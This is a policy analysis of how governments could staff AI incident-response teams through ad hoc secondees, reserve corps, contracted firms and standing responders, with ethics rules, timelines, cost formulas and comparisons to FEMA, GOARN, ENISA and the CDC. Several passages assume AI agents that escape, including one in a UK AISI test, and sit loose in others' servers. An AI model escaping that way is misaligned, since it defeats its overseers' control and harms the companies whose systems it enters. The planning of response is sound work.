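A separate law bars federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work. It was unclear whether this covered shares they received during government service. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026), the head of the federal personnel office, calls this an "existential challenge" for the US Tech Force, which borrows managers from technology companies. About 30 companies were working with the programme by January, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026).

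Kupor's office put the question to the Justice Department on 19 January 2026 and got an answer on 3 March, 43 days later. That is about twice the length of a three-week investigation. The answer, summarised in the Office of Government Ethics' *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), was that stock units someone earned before joining the government can generally go on vesting. The opinion binds the whole executive branch, so other agencies won't have to ask the same question.

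The opinion barely deals with the law on financial interests. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that the personnel office asked the lawyers to assume that borrowed staff would stay out of anything affecting their own company. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that in his day the government would not have let anyone with AI shares advise it on AI. Another lawyer asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to.

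Requiring seconded staff to stay out of their employer's affairs defeats much of the purpose of secondment in an AI incident. An Anthropic engineer is most useful when an Anthropic model has misbehaved, but can't work on that case. If the model came from OpenAI, the engineer would see a rival's logs and security weaknesses, which would give OpenAI good reason to share less. The law could also bar the engineer from that case, because a damaging finding might benefit Anthropic.

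This leaves fairly few jobs for company staff. They could examine the victim's servers, or work on an incident involving a model that neither their employer nor a close competitor made. The developer's engineers can still explain their own model without becoming government employees. They would answer questions openly on the company's behalf. Staff borrowed from universities and non-profits are usually better for independent judgement, although some researchers there also hold shares in AI companies or depend on them for grants.

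The main legal safeguards work as follows.

- An agency can classify someone as a special government employee if it expects them to serve no more than 130 days in a year. The person can then keep their normal salary from the outside employer, even if the government pays them too. The ban on handling matters that affect their finances still applies.
- Recusal keeps the person away from particular cases. An information barrier goes further and blocks access to certain files or meetings.
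- A waiver lets the person work despite a conflict. Agencies grant these case by case.

O'Brien and colleagues don't estimate how long these checks take. An ethics lawyer with the forms ready might need a day to clear a professor who owns no shares, but could easily need a week or more for an engineer with stock in three AI companies. A permanent employee also has to leave the investigation to sort out which evidence the visitor may see, when the team most needs its staff.

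Limiting the decisions borrowed staff can make takes much less time. Kupor said Tech Force would not let people from companies make purchasing decisions, according to Fortune (2026). An AI team could similarly stop borrowed staff from signing findings about who was at fault or recommending that the government block a model, since permanent staff would normally do both anyway.

An arrangement that officials have approved can still collapse once it becomes public. Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, a British government research agency, in September 2026 after joining Anthropic. The safeguards against his conflict of interest had lasted five days, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), and MPs wanted to know how the conflict had been allowed. Clifford was not a secondee, and an agency's chair has far more influence than a visiting analyst. Still, a team should assume that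 the names of its borrowed staff will become public during an incident, and be ready to explain the limits on their work.

### How quickly it could happen

The table compares ordinary times with a rushed secondment. The rushed figures for appointment and clearance are plausible values based on what O’Brien and colleagues consider possible. The other figures are guesses.

| Step | Ordinary time | Rushed, in working days |
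|---|---|---|
| Find the person | varies | 2 |
| Agree release with the employer | varies | 3 |
| Make the appointment | 3 to 6 months | 10 |
| Get clearance | several months, or over a year for the highest level | 10, for an interim clearance |
| Check conflicts of interest | varies | 5 |
| Set up equipment and accounts | a few weeks | 3 |
| Brief | varies | 1 |

The first two steps take five working days. The appointment, clearance, conflict checks and equipment take another ten if they all proceed at the same time, and the briefing takes one more, for a total of sixteen. A three-week investigation has fifteen working days, so the specialist would be ready the day after it ended. If no clearance were needed and the appointment took only five days, the specialist would be ready after eleven days and could work for the last four.

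Longer incidents leave much more time. In an eight-week investigation, even the sixteen-day version would leave 24 working days. Ad hoc secondment therefore makes most sense when the team can tell early that an incident will be long, or when it needs someone to take over evaluations its own staff have dropped. In the second situation, the team can give the secondee work that needs no clearance.

Any of the seven steps can also fail outright. If each had a 90% chance of success, all seven would succeed only 48% of the time, and the team would have to approach seven people to have a better than 90% chance of getting two. The 90% chance for each step is invented, and the calculation assumes that failures are independent. In a real crisis one company might refuse to release any of its staff, so it would be better to approach people at several employers.

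### Sending people home

At the end of a secondment, the specialist hands back the laptop, the team closes the accounts, and the specialist returns to their employer. An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act also ends automatically when the person leaves the home employer, which could happen in the middle of a case.

The most common loss when a secondee leaves is probably knowledge. Someone who has spent two weeks on a set of transcripts knows which explanations failed and why, and much of that may not reach the final report. It would help to record an hour's conversation with them before they leave and to get their employer's permission to call them afterwards. The team can arrange both easily if it asks at the start.

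The restrictions last much longer than the work. Former federal employees may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially while in government. People on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act also can't advise their own employer in connection with that work. According to O'Brien and colleagues, lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read the general ban so cautiously that returning staff can't work on the same matter there at all. A researcher who studies escaped agents might then have to give up part of their own research after three weeks of public service. Teams should explain this before the person agrees, and keep the official description of the matter as narrow as the facts allow.

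### Secondment as a routine

Many governments borrow staff all year, which gives lawyers and managers time to settle the terms. Unlike the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the Defense Department's own exchange scheme admits employees of for-profit companies. This suggests that Congress could lift the exclusion elsewhere, though O'Brien and colleagues want closer study of how the scheme handles conflicts of interest.

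The European Commission has a long-standing scheme for seconded national experts. The home employer, usually a national ministry or regulator, keeps paying the salary, and the Commission adds a living allowance. The first term lasts six months to two years, and extensions can normally bring the total to four years. The experts assist Commission officials and can't commit the Commission to anything by themselves. For the EU AI Office, the scheme could be a good source of testers who hold no shares in a developer, though an expert from the French government would be an awkward choice to investigate a French AI company. The six-month minimum makes the scheme better for building a team than for responding to a single incident.

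British civil servants can move between departments on loan, and departments can take secondees from outside government. UK AISI's published appointments were all temporary jobs, so the institute seems to hire outsiders more than it borrows them, at least at the pay level of those appointments. Its staff come from the intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, but it is unclear how many are on loan. In an emergency, Britain's best option is probably a loan from an intelligence agency, because the person will already have clearance and is unlikely to own a stake in a developer.

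Companies can also pay for specialists without lending any. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced a group of AI fellows who would spend a year building tools for the public sector. Meta gave $1 million, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, ran the scheme. This avoids putting a Meta employee inside the government, but the company presumably gains some goodwill, and it would be a poor way to fund an investigation into a Meta model.

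AISI Japan has the clearest published secondment terms. Its *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (26 December 2025), a guide to recruitment and secondment, invites companies and research bodies to send staff. The home organisation signs a contract with IPA, the agency that houses the institute. IPA then pays the home organisation according to IPA's salary scale, so a company that pays more presumably covers the difference. Most secondees work full-time, but highly specialised people can come for two or three days a week. The guide doesn't specify how long a secondment lasts.

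Full-time secondees spend one day a month back at their company, where they report on their work and ask what the company needs. The institute offers companies that lend staff up-to-date information, within the limits of confidentiality, and priority when they want a seminar speaker. A company can't bid for contracts on projects its secondee works on, but it can bid for all others.

These generous terms suit an institute that mostly writes guidance and wants companies to use it, but they would be too loose for one that investigates developers. A monthly report to the company would have to stop during an incident, and the bidding rule doesn't cover shares or secrets learned from a rival. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also the chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Japan. That is a smaller conflict than a job at an AI developer, though insurers have an interest in how governments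 judge AI risks.

Part-time secondment could nevertheless give a small team extra capacity at short notice. The institute had 35 staff, of whom 20 were full-time. If the other 15 worked two and a half days a week on average, they would do the work of seven or eight full-time people. Bringing them all in full-time during an incident would add the equivalent of another seven or eight, increasing capacity by 27% with people who already have accounts and know their colleagues. Some would refuse, and some of their employers would need them more than usual that week. But the team would already have completed six of the seven steps and would need only the employer's agreement to a few more days.

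## Reserves, rosters and retainers arranged in advance

A team with a reserve goes through the same seven steps as one that borrows staff ad hoc, but it completes most of them before an incident. It chooses people, gets them cleared, settles their pay and legal status, and sets up their accounts in advance. When an agent escapes, the team still has to phone the specialists, check that they have no stake in the case, get their employers to release them, and brief them. If that takes four working days (a guess) instead of sixteen, a specialist can work on eleven of the fifteen working days in a three-week investigation instead of none.

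A reserve can consist of individuals, of firms under contract, or of staff whom other public bodies have agreed to lend.

### A corps of individuals

The most detailed plan for AI is the National AI Reserve Corps, which O'Brien and colleagues proposed in their report with the Institute for Law & AI. An office inside a federal agency would recruit independent researchers and specialists from companies, universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres. It would choose them by skill and sponsor their security clearances straight away, and they would keep their normal jobs. In a crisis, agencies would ask the office for people, and it would decide who went where after consulting the White House.

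Reservists would be special government employees, so they could keep their outside pay. While they were active, the government would pay them ordinary federal rates, unless Congress allowed more, and encourage their employers to make up the difference. They would have job protection like that of military reservists, whose employers generally have to take them back. Joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, could take place alongside the big AI conferences that many reservists would attend anyway.

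A corps like this needn't be expensive. A Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 50 people would be a one-time cost of about $250,000. Paying them at the top federal salary for two exercises a year, of two days each, would cost about $125,000. Most of the yearly cost would be the two permanent specialists who run the corps, at $700,000 by the Institute for Progress's rate. The yearly total, before travel and any real emergency, would be about 8% of CAISI's budget, or $825,000.

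Deciding who should run the reserve is harder. The White House has prestige and has hosted technical teams before, but it lacks a large agency's administrative capacity, and a new president could drop the scheme. The Department of Energy has the scientists, but emergency response isn't its main job. It is for the Department of Homeland Security, but several researchers at leading AI companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they would be less willing to work there because they disliked its bureaucracy and some of its work. CAISSI knows the field best but is tiny and has little experience of crises. A sensible compromise would be for CAISSI to choose and test the reservists while a larger department handled clearances, pay and equipment.

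The federal personnel office could probably create the corps faster than Congress could, by adding a category to the Schedule A hiring route. The proposal still recommends a law, because only Congress can relax the pay rules and the corps would need funding from Congress anyway.

No government appears to have a working AI reserve as of early December 2026. In September, President Trump floated an "AI Force", which he compared to the Space Force, but he gave few details about its mission or authority (Graham, 2026, *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*). On 3 December, Wolfram (2026) reported in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* that the administration had accidentally revealed a task force for a new AI emergency service. Even if the plan is serious, recruiting and clearing members would normally take months.

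The US Tech Force and the EU's Scientific Panel look a little like reserves, but calling on the Tech Force's engineers would take them off full-time jobs in other agencies, and the Scientific Panel only advises.

### Contracts with firms

A government can also reserve a firm's staff by contract. The quickest way is to add a clause to existing contracts that lets it reassign the firm's specialists to an emergency. These people already have clearances and accounts, and contracting experts told O'Brien and colleagues that redirecting them can be easier than signing a new contract. But the agency has to check beforehand which contracts allow this.

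To draw on a larger pool, the agency can agree terms with several firms without saying how much work it will order. When an incident happens, the agency describes the task and the firms compete to do it. These contracts usually take months to set up, and competition will be weak in any specialty that only a few firms offer.

Teams can also use "zero-hour" retainers, under which cleared experts stay available and bill only for the hours they work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) does something similar with its advance contracts, which it awards before a disaster and uses when one comes. Experts who earn nothing for waiting have no reason to stay free, so a guaranteed minimum would help. Ten paid days a year for each of four experts would cost $105,000 at $350 an hour, the rate the most expensive consulting firm charged, and the team could use those days for exercises.

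Contracts avoid one of the biggest obstacles to borrowing people from industry, because the conflict-of-interest rules for US federal employees generally don't cover a contractor's staff. Supporters count this as an advantage, but it is also a danger for an investigation, since an engineer's shares in a developer are equally likely to affect their judgement whether a consulting firm or the government employs them. US rules on conflicts between a contracting company's interests and its government work still apply, but an AI team would have to add its own limits on personal shareholdings.

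The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is the largest current test of the contract model for digital emergencies. In August 2025 the European Commission agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, €36 million to run it (European Commission, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025) over three years (MLex, *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding*, 2025). A country under serious attack applies through its cyber crisis authority or its national incident response team. ENISA assesses the request, and a pre-selected firm does the work. Every firm has passed a check on who controls it (ENISA, *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*).

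One ENISA tender offers up to €18 million over four years for three firms to serve nine countries, an average of at most €500,000 per country per year. If an expert costs €1,500 a day, €500,000 buys 333 days of work, enough for five three-week investigations by teams of four.

ENISA promised that the Reserve would be operational by late 2025. An EU-wide exercise first tested its activation procedure in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. That month the EU also extended the Reserve to Ukraine, as it had earlier to Moldova (Help Net Security's *Ukraine can now tap EU cyber support during major attacks* (2026)). There seem to be no public reports of a country using it in a real attack, though victims don't always want publicity.

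DCOD's *Rapport annuel consolidé 2025 de l'ENISA* (2026), a Swiss summary of the agency's annual report, credits the Reserve with 145 support services in 2025. Most of them probably came from an older ENISA scheme, since the agency took charge of the Reserve only in August. Of the 145 services, 75 were penetration tests, in which specialists look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. Another 23 were exercises, and only 16 were incident response retainers.

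This emphasis on prevention is partly deliberate, because countries can convert days they haven't used for emergencies into preparation. An AI team should copy the idea. A firm could use its unused days to build test environments or repeat an old evaluation, which would also keep its staff familiar with the team's tools. The team would need to hold some days back until the end of the year, or none would be left for an incident in December.

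The comparison with AI is weaker on the supply of responders. Ordinary network intrusions support an industry of them, whereas Schons and colleagues found only five suitable AI firms after approaching 97. The EU's firms could probably help clean up servers that an agent had broken into, but somebody else would have to work out why the agent did it.

### Rosters from other public bodies

The Surge Capacity Force lets FEMA call on staff from the rest of the US government after a catastrophe. Congress authorised it in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. FEMA sends its own reservists and on-call staff first, then volunteers from elsewhere in the Department of Homeland Security, and finally volunteers from other agencies. Volunteers were meant to be ready within 48 hours and stay for up to 45 days. Their home agencies keep paying their salaries, and FEMA covers overtime and travel.

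The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) first used its Surge Capacity Force in 2012, when it sent more than 1,100 of its own staff to help after Hurricane Sandy. In January 2015 the force had 26% of its target of 15,400 people, and FEMA had no plan for finding the rest, GAO reported. The second activation, after the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017, involved 4,063 volunteers, according to DHS OIG's *FEMA Needs to Effectively Designate Volunteers and Manage the Surge Capacity Force* (2020). Of these, 2,740 came from eight parts of the department and 1,323 from 34 other agencies.

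The 2017 activation shows the value of keeping a list of volunteers. FEMA had a list of the department's own volunteers, updated quarterly, but none for other agencies. It had no contacts at those agencies until after it asked them for help, and many of their officials had never heard of the force. Giaritelli (2017) reported in *DHS has deployed 239 federal volunteers to help FEMA in hurricane-affected regions* that 239 of their people had deployed 13 days after the call went out to them. That was 18% of the eventual number. By then the force had presumably sent about 1,950 of the department's own staff, or 71% of their final total, although the department's staff had been called first. To save time, FEMA waived the training that the other agencies' volunteers were supposed to complete before deploying.

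Plenty of people were willing to help. At the Defense Department's accounting agency, over 200 employees volunteered and ten were selected (Hill, 2018, *DFAS volunteers assist in FEMA surge*). The delay came from working out who the volunteers were, what they could do and whether they had passed the checks.

FEMA set aside $109 million for the 2017 activation, or about $27,000 per volunteer on top of their normal salaries, and about $14 million of it was still unused long after the volunteers had gone home. It is unknown whether the volunteers did a good job, because FEMA measured only whether it had supplied as many people as its teams requested. Most of this experience is a poor guide for AI, since a disaster needs thousands of generalists and an AI incident needs a few specialists, but an AI roster would have much the same problems.

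The World Health Organization's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) is a closer match. It links more than 310 institutions, including health ministries, universities and laboratories. A country with an outbreak decides with the WHO what help it needs, and the WHO posts a request describing the skills needed, the urgency and the likely length of stay. A named contact at each institution puts forward candidates, and the WHO briefs those it picks and sends them out. Their employers keep paying them and find someone to cover their work.

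From 2000 to 2024, the network sent 3,635 experts to 184 operations in 118 countries and territories, for about 121,000 days (Salmon and Effler, 2025, *Twenty-four years of response*). It averaged seven or eight operations a year, with about 20 experts each. Spread evenly, those days would have kept only 13 people in the field, so a large reserve can provide only a very small workforce at any given time. In the Western Pacific, which Salmon and Effler studied in detail, the median stay was 27 days, long enough for a three-week AI investigation.

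The network promises rapid help, but Salmon and Effler report how long experts stayed, not how long they took to arrive. They call the network highly effective based on the number of missions and partners. These figures show that institutions have lent people without compensation for a quarter of a century, which is impressive, but they provide little evidence about whether outbreaks ended sooner. Salmon and Effler acknowledge that they didn't assess the effect of the missions, and their affiliations include the WHO's regional office.

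During Covid-19, many countries needed the same experts at once, and few could be sent abroad. *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports 89 missions to and within the Western Pacific between January 2020 and May 2023. They totalled 4,558 days in the field, an average of fewer than four people at a time in a region of 1.9 billion. The much smaller SARS outbreak of 2003 had drawn 78 people. Border closures explain part of the difference, but the institutions that lend epidemiologists were also dealing with the pandemic at home. AI incidents that arrive in clusters would put the same strain on a reserve.

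### How a long list shrinks

Reserves usually look bigger than they are because the same people appear on several lists. A well-known specialist in AI evaluation could be a national reservist, a named expert in two firms' bids and an adviser to another country's institute, and all four organisations would count them as available. In GOARN's records, ten of the 64 institutions that supplied people for missions involving the Western Pacific accounted for 56% of the 408 missions, which suggests how narrow such a pool can be.

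Suppose a team needs a crew of four people with different skills, and lists seven people for each role. In ordinary times, each person has an even chance of being free. In a cluster of incidents, when their employers need them too, the chance falls to one in four. The table shows how likely the team is to fill all four roles, and how that changes if two of the seven people for each role are also on another team's list and that team has called them first. The availability figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person's availability is independent of the others'.

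| | All seven on this list only | Two of the seven already taken |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 97% | 88% |
| Cluster of incidents | 56% | 34% |

A list of 28 people, as large as many of these teams, would therefore fail to produce a single full crew in nearly half of clusters, even without any double-counting. Supporters of a national corps reasonably argue that one office with one list would address double-counting by stopping agencies from competing for the same people. But reservists could still be on firms' or other countries' lists unless they had to declare every commitment, which would be easy to require when they join.

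Employers can still refuse to release people. In 2017 federal volunteers needed their supervisors' approval (Washington Examiner's *DHS asks all federal agencies to volunteer for hurricane response team*), and even some of FEMA's own staff declined to deploy in the disasters of 2017 and 2018 (GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce*). O'Brien and colleagues suggest tax incentives, modest payments and public recognition for employers, as well as job protection for reservists. Job protection matters to a junior engineer who could be sacked for going. It does less for a senior engineer who fears missing a product launch, and less to stop a company from quietly discouraging its staff from joining.

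Reservists are also unlikely to be able to work on their own employer's models. The office can record shareholdings in advance, but it can't know which company will have the next incident. If half the machine learning engineers on the list worked for one developer, an incident there would make them all unavailable. The office should therefore recruit people with each skill from several developers and from organizations that aren't developers.

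Supporters point out that reservists keep their technical skills current through their normal jobs, at no cost to the government, which is probably the best argument for using outsiders. But their knowledge of government procedure fades. Someone who learned to keep a chain of custody at one exercise may not remember how 18 months later. Clearances can lapse too, since a contractor's employee needs a new one after more than 24 months without access to classified information.

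Lists go out of date as people change jobs. If a fifth of the people on a list move each year, after three years only about half are still with the employer who agreed to release them. An academic who joins an AI company also acquires a conflict of interest that the list doesn't show. Records of skill need checking too, because FEMA field officials had trouble with staff whose official qualifications were unreliable, according to the same GAO audit. Phoning each person on a list of 50 twice a year would take perhaps a week of somebody's time. The Surge Capacity Force's experience suggests that this work gets neglected because it isn't urgent until the list is needed, when it is too late to update it.

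A reserve's usefulness also depends on the permanent staff who direct it. In November 2024, after two hurricanes, only 4% of FEMA's incident managers were free to deploy, according to HSToday's *GAO*. GAO found that undertrained surge staff were among the problems in the disaster response in that period. It warned that staff cuts may make matters worse, since FEMA shrank from about 25,800 to 23,350 employees in the first five months of 2025.

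The proposal for an AI corps accepts part of this point, at least for contractors, who mustn't drift into directing federal staff or making decisions for them. It says agencies need enough expertise of their own to manage contractors' work. A small team can therefore use only a few outsiders at a time. If one experienced lead can direct four outsiders, and the team has two leads free, it can use eight reservists, however many are on the list.

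Recruiting former staff is the most likely way to raise that ceiling, because they already know the procedures and the people. Outbreak response relies on alumni to some extent. A network linked to an Australian master's degree in applied epidemiology supplied 30 of the 408 missions, more than all but two other partners, and alumni of a European training scheme supplied another five. An AI team that hires for two-year tours will have people leaving every year, and could ask each of them to join the reserve before they go.

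## Standing staff, secondees and reserves compared

If one experienced lead can direct only four outsiders, a team needs some permanent responders whatever other help it arranges. How many depends on how soon each kind of help arrives, what it costs and how much of it remains a year later. The table compares one specialist of each kind in a three-week investigation. It uses the earlier rough estimates of speed and cost for American agencies, converted at $1.35 to the pound.

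| Measure | Standing responder | Ad hoc secondee | Reservist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start useful work | within an hour, from an on-call rota | 11 to 16 working days | about 4 working days |
| Yearly cost when idle | about £200,000, less the value of other work | nothing | about £12,000, in a corps of 50 |
| Cost of three weeks' work | the evaluations that have to wait | £7,000 for a federal salary, up to £29,000 for a firm's engineer | the same |
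| Independence from developers | good, though some will want jobs there later | poor for company staff, better for academics | conflicts are on file, but nobody knows which developer will be involved |
| Access to secrets | clearance and model access in place | often none at the start | clearance in place, model access still to agree |
| Knowledge left after a year | most of it | a report and perhaps a recorded conversation | some, if the person comes to exercises |

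A secondee borrowed ad hoc costs nothing until needed, but much of the effort of bringing one in is the same however short the stay. In *Perspectives on deployment of humanitarian workers through operational partnerships*, which covers the emergency health response for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, one interviewee complained that recruitment took the same time however long people stayed. Another said that those who contributed most had stayed for more than three months. These are opinions, and people who are doing well are probably more likely to stay on. Still, a three-week investigation gives a newcomer even less time to become useful.

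Some of the same interviewees wanted to keep lead roles for people who would stay longer. O'Brien and colleagues similarly heard in Washington that project managers and leaders are hard to bring in for a limited time. They also found that a biologist and a machine learning engineer usually need far longer than a crisis lasts to develop a shared technical language. The most valuable permanent member during a surge may therefore be someone who understands both fields reasonably well, even if the borrowed specialists know more about each.

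The four-day estimate for reservists may be optimistic. *Outbreak response capacity of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* reports a 2022 survey of the WHO network's partners in Asia and the Pacific. Of the 47 institutions that replied, only 19 said they could send someone immediately, and only 21 had ever sent anyone through the network. If AI organisations were no more ready, a government that counted every organisation on its list as immediately available would overestimate its reserve by a factor of about two and a half.

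Standing staff are the most independent of the companies, but not necessarily of ministers. After the US administration stopped its testing centre from publishing assessments in June 2026, the centre's own employees had little room to object. A professor on loan has another job to go back to and may find it easier to complain if officials suppress a finding, within the limits of any confidentiality terms they signed.

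A team with more permanent responders is more likely to keep someone who worked on an incident. If each permanent employee has a 20% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of four permanent responders still works there a year after an incident. If one permanent lead directed four borrowed people, the chance that the lead is still there is 80%, or 50% if staff serve two-year tours and half leave each year. Having a second permanent employee follow the case raises these chances to 96% and 75%, which is worth part of one person's time.

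### When one more permanent responder pays

A simple rule brings the costs together. Let *c* be the yearly cost of a standing responder, *v* the yearly value of the work they do between incidents, and *p* the share of the year when the team needs them for response. Without them, the team pays a substitute at a yearly rate *s* and suffers a loss from delay and inexperience at a yearly rate *L*, but only for the share *p*. The team should keep one more standing responder if

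*c* − *v*(1 − *p*) < *p*(*s* + *L*).

The left side is the person's cost minus the value of their other work, and the right side is what the team would spend and lose without them. *L* is the hardest quantity to know, so it helps to solve for how large it would have to be for the inequality to hold, which gives *L* > (*c* − *v*(1 − *p*))/*p* − *s*.

The following numbers are illustrative. UK AISI's top salary with pension is £166,600, so £200,000 is a plausible *c* after payroll tax and equipment. A substitute at £300,000 a year falls in the upper half of what consulting firms charged in the trial by Schons and colleagues. The values of *p* come from the team with six three-week incidents a year. It needs its first crew for the 29.3% of the year when at least one incident is open, and a second crew for the 4.8% when two or more are open.

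| Value of work between incidents | *L* must exceed, first crew | *L* must exceed, second crew |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | about £380,000 | about £3.9 million |
| £150,000 a year | about £20,000 | about £900,000 |

These thresholds are less alarming than they look because they are rates for a full year of continuous response. With no other work to do, a member of the first crew has to prevent losses of about £112,000 a year, or £19,000 per incident. Preventing that much seems likely if a late start would leave an agent loose in somebody's servers for another week. A member of the second crew has to prevent £186,000 of losses in only one or two incidents a year. With useful work between incidents, that falls to £43,000.

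The case for a second crew depends heavily on whose losses count. Most of the damage falls on the hacked company and its customers, while the team's budget covers only the staff. A finance ministry that looks only at the team's accounts will nearly always find too little loss to justify a second crew.

The rule is sensitive to details that a manager could easily overlook. The 4.8% is based on the second crew handing over its case as soon as the first crew is free. In practice it would probably keep the case to the end, which raises its share of the year to about 7.4% and lowers the £900,000 threshold to about £520,000. Training has the opposite effect. If responders spend a quarter of a two-year tour learning the job, the team needs one and a third posts for each person who is ready, and the £380,000 rises to about £610,000.

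Whether incidents cluster matters most. With 18 incidents a year arriving independently, a third crew is needed about 9% of the time, and a member with no other work has to prevent losses at a rate of about £2 million a year. If the same incidents arrive in threes, the third crew is needed as often as the first, and the threshold falls back to £380,000. *L* also rises in a cluster because substitutes are hardest to borrow then, though each related incident takes less work.

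A reserve costs money even when nobody calls on it. A corps of 50 at $825,000 a year costs about £12,000 per person, and reliably filling one seat in ordinary times took seven reservists, or about £85,000 a year. A second-crew member who does £150,000 worth of other work costs a net £57,000 a year. An idle private reserve could therefore cost a small team more than hiring another evaluator. A corps of 200 serving several agencies would cost about £31,000 per seat, since most of the expense is the two people who run it. Reserves therefore make more sense as a national service than as something each team builds.

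### Combining evaluation and response

The value of work between incidents affects the thresholds more than anything else a manager controls. A unit that only responded to AI incidents would be hard to justify beyond its first crew, but the net cost of the same responders is much lower if they work in an evaluation team. If an evaluator's ordinary work is worth at least £159,000 a year, a place in the first crew covers its cost even when *L* is zero. For the second crew, the figure is £195,000. A team that would have hired another evaluator anyway gets a responder at almost no extra cost.

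This holds only if the evaluation work can wait. If every week on an incident also spoils a second week of evaluation, because a model's release date passes or the tester has to start again, the first crew's threshold rises from £20,000 to about £170,000. The second crew's threshold barely changes, since interruptions are rare. A team should therefore send its test-builders and researchers to incidents first and its release testers last. The value of an additional evaluator also falls as a team grows, so the rule doesn't justify expanding a team indefinitely.

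*An innovative and integrated model for global outbreak response and research* presents the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team as a case study in combining outbreak response with research. Between outbreaks, the team's specialists do research that they can put down in an emergency, just as an AI team can put down test-building when an incident occurs.

The strongest objection to combining evaluation and incident response is that it compromises the team's independence. An evaluator who cleared a model in March may have to investigate in June why it escaped, and has a reason to find that nobody could have foreseen it. UK AISI's position was even more awkward in August, because the incident happened in its own test. Separate teams would avoid this conflict, but at the thresholds above a small government can hardly afford both. A cheaper remedy is to have another country's institute review any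 investigation that involves the team's own work.

Under the rule, a team of about thirty would staff its first two crews with permanent evaluators and draw on a shared national reserve for the third crew and for rare skills. It would use ad hoc secondees mainly to take over dropped evaluations when an incident lasts for months.

### The CDC before and after Ebola

The best natural comparison is at the CDC. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, the agency had no formal pool of trained responders on call. It launched a standing Global Rapid Response Team in June 2015, before the epidemic had ended. *Establishment of CDC Global Rapid Response Team to Ensure Global Health Security* (Stehling-Ariza, Lefevre and colleagues, 2017) describes both periods.

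During the epidemic the CDC drew staff from across the agency, typically for 30 days at a time. About 4,000 people took part in some way. The constant rotation disrupted relationships with local governments, and managers struggled to find people with the right languages and skills. *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners’ Contributions* adds that identifying, training and sending so many staff strained the agency's personnel systems and made continuity difficult in the early months.

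The new team had 18 dedicated responders, who could leave at once and stay in the field for up to six months, and a roster of more than 400 people with other jobs at the CDC. Roster members are on call for two months a year. The agency picks months when their home units can spare them, and their supervisors approve the absence beforehand. At least 50 people are on call in any month, and the mix of skills is similar from month to month.

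| | Ebola response, July 2014 to March 2016 | Global Rapid Response Team, September 2015 to December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilisations | about 2,000, by 1,400 people | 291 |
| Days worked | about 80,000 | 10,148 |
| People working at any time, on average | 127 | 21 |
| Average length | 40 days | 35 days |
| Mobilisations per person | 1.4 | 1.3, for the Zika response |
| First arrival | no figure | 2 days after a hurricane in Haiti |

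The averages are simple divisions of the published totals, and the two periods overlap by seven months.

The team's arrival in Haiti in two days in October 2016 is impressive, but hurricanes are forecast, the CDC already had an office there, and some of the responders had worked in the country after the 2010 earthquake. There is no comparable arrival time for Ebola. Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, blame a "preventable and costly" delay, both local and global, for letting the epidemic grow. The disease was first reported on 23 March 2014, and the CDC activated its agency-wide response on 9 July, 108 days later. That gap reflects decisions by several governments as well as a shortage of staff, and it doesn't show when the first CDC employee arrived. The team may well have made the agency faster, but the published figures can't show by how much.

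There is no sign of more repeat deployments either. One reason to have a standing team is that the same people deploy repeatedly and improve, but mobilisations per person hardly changed. The average was still 1.4 in the first half of 2020, when 726 CDC staff made 1,009 trips to help American health departments with Covid-19, according to *CDC Deployments to State, Tribal, Local, and Territorial Health Departments*. Of those staff, 71% went only once. This is a weak test because the periods differ in length and the Covid figures cover the whole agency. The experience probably built up among the 18 dedicated responders, whose trips nobody has counted separately.

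The new arrangement looks best in its effect on home units, though the evidence is a single case. When yellow fever broke out in Angola in 2016, the CDC's specialists in such diseases were already busy with Zika. The team sent 22 people to Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the specialists guided them from headquarters. Without the roster, the agency would have had to pull experts off Zika or send less help. Stehling-Ariza and colleagues give no figures for the work that home units lost before or after 2015, so it is unclear whether planned on-call months reduced the total disruption or only made it easier to bear.

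The size of the dedicated team fits the cost rule fairly well. On average 21 people were working at any time, slightly more than the 18 dedicated staff, but Zika accounted for 65% of the days worked. Without it the average would have been about seven. So the CDC employed enough dedicated people for ordinary emergencies and relied on the roster for large ones. Another Ebola epidemic on the same scale would still require 127 people, and the 18 dedicated staff and the 50 on call would together supply just over half of them.

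This is evidence for a mixture of standing staff and reservists, and we can learn little from it about standing staff alone. CDC employees wrote all of it, and nobody compared the CDC with a similar agency that had no such team. An AI institute can't find 400 reservists among its own staff, but it can copy the on-call months. If each person is on call for two months a year, six people cover one role all year, and 24 cover a crew of four. That is slightly fewer than the 28 needed for a list of seven names per role, and the arrangement is more dependable because the employer has already agreed to the dates. But a company can break such a promise more easily than a CDC supervisor can, because the company and the institute have no common director who will make it release anyone.

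### Proposals for larger permanent teams

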